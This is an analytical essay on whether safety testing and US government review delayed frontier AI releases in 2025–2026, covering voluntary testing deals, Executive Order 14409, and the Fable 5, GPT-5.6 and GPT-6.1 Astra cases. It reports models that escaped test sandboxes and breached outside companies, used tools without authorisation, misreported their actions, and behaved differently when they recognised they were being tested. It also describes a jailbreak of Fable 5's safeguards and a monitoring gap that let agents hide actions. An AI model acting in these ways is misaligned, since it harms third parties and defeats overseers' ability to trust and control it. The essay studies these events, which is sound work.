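The American side of this work relied on agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with US AISI in August 2024. When TIME wrote about the institutes in January 2025, Donald Trump's election had put US AISI's future in doubt, but it survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI also agreed to give American officials early access to new models for national security testing. Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, described this as companies voluntarily restraining themselves.

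Five large American developers were then taking part, and CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations. If all of them came after August 2024, the average was about two a month. The total seems inconsistent with the idea that every government test creates a long queue, but it doesn't show how long each evaluation took or whether a company waited for the result. All of these agreements came before the June 2026 executive order.

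Britain's institute also tested more models, reaching 16 by January 2025 and over 30 by that October, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of its access became much deeper. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes giving the US and British governments several early versions of the filters that protect its models against jailbreaks. Officials attacked the filters before and after deployment, and Anthropic's engineers used the findings to strengthen them. This kind of testing runs alongside development, so it doesn't have to wait for a finished model.

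But companies could also withdraw access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had not given the British institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, while selected American organisations could use it. The institute could still test the model later, but its findings could no longer change the safeguards before launch. A year earlier, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil society groups were worried that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its testing commitments by releasing models in a new way.

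CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. In a parliamentary exchange reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds observed that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. Tests that cannot block a release place little burden on developers, partly because developers may ignore the results.

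### Shorter testing windows

In November 2023 Clifford predicted that competition would shorten testing. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff and a few outside contractors. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this worked only because OpenAI had no serious rival then. He said that with the next model, each month of testing would be a month without customers, and the pressure to release early would be very strong.

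The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had been given six months to test GPT-4, while some had less than a week to test OpenAI's new o3 model. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, including through automated tests.

By July 2026 the complaint was more general. Testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time before release than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many had to share one connection to the model with other testers, with a cap on use. The cap matters as much as the number of days, because if four teams split one allowance for eight days, each gets the equivalent of two days' full use. A test that needs thousands of long runs may not fit. Tests also needed more and more computing power, and models were more often cheating or recognising that they were being tested.

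The fall from six months to under a week exaggerates the change, because Clifford's six months covered OpenAI's whole testing programme, whereas the o3 figure describes what some testers got. Access did not shrink everywhere. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 in August 2025, and outside testers examined Mythos Preview during the six weeks between its wide internal use and its limited release. Even so, testers at several organisations described shrinking access, though they had some reason to keep quiet about it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Chan attributed both the short windows and the limited access to this dependence.

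### Cheap tests or shortened tests

These accounts suggest that release schedules shortened testing more than testing delayed releases, but this is difficult to confirm. If a company schedules the launch first and gives testers whatever time is left, the measured delay from testing will be zero, however long an adequate test would have taken.

OpenAI's explanation is probably partly right. Automated tests replace some slow manual work, and they can run on snapshots before the official testing window opens. More frequent releases also mean smaller changes between models. A developer that gives testers one month with each of six models a year provides as much total time as one that gives them six months with a single model. If each new model resembles the last, testers can reuse most of their tests and look mainly for differences, as the institutes did when they compared Sonnet and o1 with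 earlier models.

Automation doesn't explain testing windows of less than a week, though. Even UK AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting the results, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. When they show a worrying jump in ability, it wants staff to spend another one to two weeks drawing out the model's abilities by hand and devising new attacks, before any full red-teaming. A tester with five days can run the automated tests but can't follow up a bad result, which is when the extra time matters most.

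Testers' statements also suggest that the windows were too short, but they deserve somewhat less weight because testers have a professional interest in getting more time. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks and that greater confidence would take a lot more resources, but that would be true after any test, however long. Stronger evidence would be a list of serious faults that users found soon after launch and that testers could have found with two more weeks. The public record contains no systematic list of this kind.

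Most likely, companies set the testing windows to suit their launches, and better tools made the shorter windows less damaging than they would have been in 2023. This supports the weak claim, that running evaluations adds little time, only for the tests that companies were willing to accept. It does not show how much time a test would add if it were long enough to investigate a surprising result.

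### Why a test before release may come too late

METR objects to when the test happens, so a longer window just before launch would not resolve its objection. METR argues that testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the person who buys them, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger the public while the company still keeps it private. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before anyone deploys the product.

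Theft is the hardest of these dangers to address with a late test. A company can end the risk from a model's use by taking it off the market or stopping its own staff from using it. But once the model exists, someone can steal its weights even if nobody is running it. Even testing before internal use would therefore be too late to prevent the risk of theft, so METR wants companies to use forecasts made before training to avoid building models that their protections can't handle. METR also objects to the secrecy of the usual arrangement, in which a few chosen organisations test a model privately and the public may not know it exists until launch. It wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities earlier and give whistleblowers much stronger protection.

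METR still considers testing before release necessary to guard against criminals who would misuse a public model. UK AISI has similarly suggested testing whenever a model in training overtakes the best existing one, and again after release if the developer adds new tools or outsiders find ways to draw out new abilities. By July 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, considered public release "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with the wrong goals could do damage during training or internal tests. That month, OpenAI's models caused harm before release when they breached Hugging Face during a safety evaluation.

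## Releases held back by the US government in 2026

In June 2026 the US government went beyond asking for access to models and sought to limit who could use them. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted customers. Critics of voluntary testing had predicted that it would lead to companies needing permission to release models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on general sale by 9 July, so the length of each delay is known, and the dates give some idea of how much of that time was spent on testing.

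### What the June order covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about protecting computer systems from attack. Section 3, on frontier models, covers only cyber capabilities. It gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring them, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking ability would fall outside the order.

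Every step is voluntary for the developer. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order sets no penalty for staying out, and Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. But the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners.

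Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have exclusive access. Nine weeks passed between Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. A 30-day review followed by a partner stage of that length would keep a model from the public for about three months, though a developer could use much of that time to build safeguards, as Anthropic did.

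The order contains no pass mark and no procedure for cases where officials find a problem or want more time. Its statement that it does not create a licence applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the government used against Anthropic.

### From 90 days to 30

An early draft of the executive order would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that a later draft made it voluntary but asked for up to 90 days of access, while companies pushed for 14. Trump planned to sign this version on 21 May. He rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser,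 according to a Politico report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks had reportedly told officials that the voluntary scheme was acceptable, but Fortune (2026), also citing Politico, reports that he then told Trump it would work as a licensing regime in practice, slow releases, and be easy for a later administration to make compulsory.

Cutting the review period to 30 days changed Sacks's mind. On the day of the signing, he called the cut a "game changer" that let companies comply "without delaying new model releases", as quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

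For a company with a month of other release work, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would mean that testing added no delay. But if companies had expected 30 days to cause no delay, they would have had little reason to push for 14, unless they were just bargaining. Sacks's claim also leaves out the partner stage and any repairs that follow a bad result.

Sacks expected few models to need a review. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he wrote that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to small updates. The order itself does not exempt small updates. If the NSA fixed the threshold at roughly the level of Mythos, every later model of that ability would cross it, including minor updates, and reviews would become more common as other developers caught up. If the threshold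 rose with the best public models, fewer models would need a review.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned instead that a government with a say in who gets a model early could use that influence against companies it was in conflict with.

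### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic cuts off all customers | |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns to selected US organisations | OpenAI opens a preview for vetted partners |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
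| 9 July | | OpenAI opens general access |

Anthropic released Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this testing delayed the launch.

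Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in software, and it found several and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's report reached the government, which feared that hostile users could do the same. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

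The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

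Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its fuller account, mentions the code and reports that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new, and a safeguard had failed without exposing the dangerous capability it was meant to restrict.

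Officials wanted the fault fixed before Fable came back. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that this was impossible, because the "jailbreak" amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and a model that can repair security flaws must be able to find them. On this view, the only options were to allow such requests or to remove much of Fable's ability to program. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests, so Fable came back slightly less useful.

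Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days. Measuring the problem can have taken little of that time, because Anthropic had examined the demonstration and compared it with other models by the first evening. Training and checking the filter took longer. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has not published how many days this work took, so repairs could account for most of the wait or only a small part of it.

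Mythos 5 was the first model to come back, on 26 June, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable. The government let Anthropic supply it to a select group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The deciding factor was who would use it. In July, anyone in the world could use Fable, but Mythos 5 was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to Reuters's report on the launch of GPT-5.6, published in Cyprus Mail as *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were therefore waiting for approval, not for a test or a repair.

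The conditions for lifting the controls were also partly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter, described in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols and future model releases. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Four weeks before he spoke of approval, the administration had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

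The controls may also have slowed research, which delaying a launch usually doesn't do. They barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's newest models. Those employees could still use older models, so research did not stop, and nobody has published an estimate of any slowdown.

A shared way of judging jailbreaks might have prevented most of this. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a technique on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, and Anthropic could have trained the new filter while customers kept using the model.

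### GPT-5.6

Before launching the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the models could do. The largest, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers in OpenAI's tests but had not built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level of its safety policy. The government still asked OpenAI to limit the initial release. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced that only a small group of partners would get the models at first and that OpenAI had told the government who they were.

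OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he objected to the government's control over customers: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

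CAISI then ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer officials' questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. General access opened on 9 July. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) confirms the date and says the models might take another 24 hours to reach everyone.

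The public therefore waited 13 days. Testing could have taken all of that time, since even UK AISI's automated tests can take two weeks. But OpenAI had spent several weeks before the preview attacking its own safeguards, and if CAISI had run its additional tests during those weeks, they would probably have caused no delay. The tests started too late for that because nobody had yet decided when a developer should hand over a model or what the government would do with it. When the preview began, the agencies still had five weeks left to design that procedure.

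The government can have delayed the release by at most thirteen days. OpenAI might have started with a preview anyway, since it gave its own reasons for releasing the models in phases, including uncertainty about how people might combine them with other tools. The restriction applied to customers, so there is no reason to think it delayed access for OpenAI's researchers.

The most pessimistic forecast was wrong. Hyperdimensional predicted in June that officials would refuse every request for release because no standard existed, but they approved both models within three weeks. Its point about unpredictability has more support. A week into the Fable suspension, thezvi put the chance that it would end by 1 July at slightly under 50%. It ended that day, but customers and developers trying to plan in mid-June had little basis for predicting that.

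The worry about foreign rivals also had some basis. Hindustan Times cited a CNBC report that strict American controls could help Chinese AI companies grow faster. One of them, Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 for free download in June. But it was pitched at a level between two older Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8 throughout the 19-day suspension. The suspension therefore gave them more reason to distrust American suppliers than to switch to a rival for a better product.

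### How little the test results counted

CAISI had only a peripheral role in both decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Its tests apparently had little influence on the outcome. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes the real process as a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

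This account and the reports that the government approved GPT-5.6 after CAISI's tests may both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. CAISI did test the model before the approval, but there is no sign that any result would have led to a different decision. The government had published no standard for GPT-5.6 to meet, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot check whether the tests affected the decision.

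Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may have made its treatment harsher. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In April, the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI after four days in the job. Londoño had this kind of conflict in mind. But officials also held back OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with them, so hostility can't be the whole explanation. The companies also responded differently, as OpenAI agreed to a request while Anthropic turned one down and then received a legal order. That sequence may worry developers deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme more than the hostility does.

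Neither case is good evidence that running safety tests slows releases. Testers had examined Fable before its launch without visible delay, and CAISI could have examined GPT-5.6 earlier. Both cases do count against the strong claim, which also covers repairs and gates, because officials delayed GPT-5.6 by up to 13 days and interrupted Fable's release for 19 days.

### The August framework

The voluntary framework should have removed much of this uncertainty, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and planned to meet AI companies the following Tuesday, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

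The secrecy also covers unclassified parts of the framework. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios reporting, reports that the criteria for covered models and the method of measuring their cyber capabilities would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. An official said that unclassified material would not necessarily be published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and companies wanted to know early whether the rules would apply to their next models. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

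There are reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something from them. But the government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a developer can appeal without revealing anything about how it tests for hacking skills.

Developers that have read the framework may now be able to start reviews early enough to avoid a delay, which was Sacks's argument for the 30-day window. Their customers, and smaller developers that did not comment on the draft, are less able to plan. Outsiders also can't judge whether the procedure works. OpenAI has reportedly submitted GPT-6 Astra, a later model, to the government, but outsiders can't tell from the submission alone how long the review took or whether it delayed the launch.

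### Testing by one government after another

US officials have also reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. Testing in sequence could delay a release even if neither government took longer over its own tests. Suppose each government needs 20 days for testing and the company has 30 days of other work to do before release. If both governments test at once, they finish ten days before the company does. If Britain has to wait for the United States, testing takes 40 days and delays the release by ten. A third government that also needed 20 days and had to wait for the first two would add another 20 days to the delay.

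Repairs widen the gap between testing together and testing in turn. When two governments test the same version at the same time, the developer can fix everything they find in one round. When they test in turn, the second may find a new fault after the developer has repaired the first, and the first government may then want to check the new version. Testing in turn has one advantage, because the second team can skip what the first has covered and examine the improved safeguards. That works only if the first team shares its results, and the American benchmarks are classified.

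A developer can avoid the delay by starting tests earlier, on snapshots from training, or by giving the second government less time to test. Giving it less time is easier, since developers can launch without British tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. An American-first rule would therefore most likely leave British testers a few days at the end, or none, without changing the release date.

That would be a poor way to save time. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported findings privately, but judging by the public record, the rule would restrict the tester that has found more vulnerabilities. The two institutes tested models jointly in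 2024, so the work doesn't require them to take turns.

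## Delays that companies chose after testing or incidents

The US government kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for at most 13. Anthropic and OpenAI imposed longer delays on themselves in 2026, some of which held up research as well as sales. Test results prompted some delays, and others followed accidents or a general decision to be more careful.

| When (2026) | What the company held back | For how long | What prompted it | Did research continue? |
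|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos Preview | For good; a newer model of its class came out nine weeks later | Tests of its hacking ability | Yes |
| July | OpenAI: research jobs in which its best models could run code or use the internet | Varied; some jobs were still waiting on 18 August | The Hugging Face incident | In part |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and tests of Astra | In part |
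| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | The Hugging Face incident and tests of Astra | Yes, in smaller runs |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Not on those models |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a month after the planned date | Tests of its behaviour | Yes, once the September pause ended |
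| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some new models | Not disclosed | Weak filters against misuse | Apparently |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident | Yes, on existing models |

Google also reportedly put limits on its Gemini 4 Argon model in October.

An earlier case isolates the time that testing takes better than any of these. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed, although rivals were preparing launches and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, almost a week of tests showed that the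 model was less capable than the team had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Anthropic had nothing to fix, so testing accounted for the whole delay, which was less than a week.

### The four months before a public Mythos

Anthropic's largest claim about its own restraint concerns Mythos Preview. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, listed nine recent actions as signs that the company only wanted to be the first to build superintelligence. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, reports that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but didn't release one to the public until June, because its protections against cyber misuse weren't ready. Amodei argued that the wait gave many companies time to prepare for AI that is good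 at hacking. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that Anthropic also probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Four months is an overestimate of the delay, because Anthropic was also building the newer model it released in June. Anthropic lost revenue and customers by giving up its lead in products on sale, but it kept its research advantage because its staff used Mythos Preview from February.

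### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Other developers then disclosed similar accidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems. On 5 August, Meta disclosed a break-in during a cybersecurity test. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, also during a test of its hacking skills.

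A realistic test of hacking ability has to let a model attack something. A flaw in the test's isolation may never matter with a weak model, but it becomes dangerous once a model is good enough to exploit it. Developers therefore need to make these tests more secure as models improve, and a developer that hasn't done so may have to stop work until it does.

According to OpenAI's August statement, the company stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access immediately after the incident. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of job separately before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest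 planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour. Many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

The Astra evaluations can't have caused the first stoppage, because OpenAI hadn't yet reached its conclusion about that model. Without the start date of the two-week pause, it's impossible to tell how much of it the evaluations caused.

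OpenAI's main rivals did not stop when it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier, in a 186-page risk report, that it didn't need to pause work on its best models while its existing safeguards held. Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an automated monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, and that they stopped the run roughly two and a half hours later. That was slower than the company's new rules allowed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the August procedure required staff to pause a run unless they established within 30 minutes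 that the alert was a false alarm.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. After repairs, work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*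 (2026).

Together the two training pauses lasted 25 days. About eleven weeks passed between the Hugging Face incident and 1 October, so if both pauses covered the same models, reinforcement learning on them stopped for nearly a third of that time. This is the largest known interruption to frontier research in 2026. The pauses are evidence against the strong claim that a full safety regime adds little time, because OpenAI's security and monitoring rules directly stopped research jobs. They are much weaker evidence of how long safety tests take. Better isolation from the start would have prevented much of the delay, and OpenAI would have needed that isolation anyway to train models with these abilities safely.

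### What the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The model was meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 28 September the company cancelled the launch because of its own test results. This is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release, because there had been no accident involving this model and no government had asked OpenAI to wait.

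In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra carried on with a project without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools and services when that was unsafe. It also misreported which actions it had taken. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessors.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within authorised limits and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer database, but the agent's account can't edit one of the tables. A lazy agent stops there, while a persistent one looks for a way around the limit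 that the user never authorised, such as using a colleague's password it has come across. Training that mainly rewards finished tasks can encourage such workarounds, because they also finish the task. Ideally the agent explains the problem and asks the user what to do, but an agent that asks too often isn't much use for long tasks.

The repair therefore had to preserve an improvement that customers would value. OpenAI kept the underlying base model and planned to look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, which is much quicker than starting again with pretraining. But Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause, and wanted evidence that the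 improvement held beyond those tests. A quick return to the market could mean that the repair was easy or that it was superficial.

### How late GPT-6.1 Astra's replacement was

GPT-6.1 was due in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers therefore waited between one day (31 October to 1 November) and 60 days (1 October to 30 November) longer than planned. The midpoint, about a month, is a reasonable estimate of the delay.

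The effect on customers may be smaller. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, customers missed one intermediate version and received the next on time. If the cancellation pushed GPT-6.2 back, later models may be late too. OpenAI hasn't published its original schedule or how many days the retraining took. The September training pause may also have contributed, since the repair required reinforcement learning and the pause lasted until three days after the cancellation.

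Outsiders also don't know the pass mark, the model's scores, or whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the available information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI had other reasons to look cautious that week. Its chief executive was about to address a developer conference, AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. These circumstances may have made OpenAI more willing to act on the test results, though they don't cast doubt on the results themselves.

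OpenAI's treatment of the previous model suggests that its standard was narrower than the cancellation implies. Testers found that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Mint also reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

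OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite an inconclusive result, but held back GPT-6.1 after clear signs of worse behaviour. If OpenAI generally applies its standard this way, evaluation awareness makes releases faster. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them gives the company fewer failures to act on, and the testers' doubts don't delay its release.

Anthropic gained some advantage when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. It launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Customers choosing a new model that month had one fewer option from OpenAI, though they could still use GPT-6 Astra.

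### Anthropic's four delays

On 30 November Amodei disclosed four ways in which Anthropic was delaying its own work, and some news reports confused them. One was a six-week delay to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes this as a delay to a model's release, but the model doesn't exist yet and its release date is unknown.

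According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei did not tie the pretraining delay to any particular incident or concern and said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Scripps News reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. Nobody at Anthropic has named a test the company was waiting for or a result it had to address. The six-week delay is therefore weak evidence about whether testing itself slows development, although it is often cited as an example of safety slowing AI down.

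WPXI reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than a year. But in Lifland's simulation, such a delay to one pretraining run sets progress back by only a few days if other research continues. Both can be right, because six weeks is a large part of a commercial lead of three or four months, but researchers can spend those weeks improving the models they already have.

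Two of the other delays are better evidence, although they received less attention. Anthropic paused the general release of some new frontier models because an assessment found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That limit may have slowed research. But Anthropic didn't name the models or give dates, so outsiders can't estimate either delay. The release pause can't have covered all new models for long, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

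The fourth is Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers will not use the model for work meant to make future models more capable, but they may use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The wait is much longer than the 24 hours for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but on the illustrative figures used earlier, it would slow development by only 2 to 10%.

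Researchers need access to a new model to study its faults, so without the exemption, the two weeks that the rule provides for finding them would be wasted. But the exemption also makes the rule hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has not promised to log which jobs used the new model or to publish such a log. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic, including METR staff, could check this if their access covers those records.

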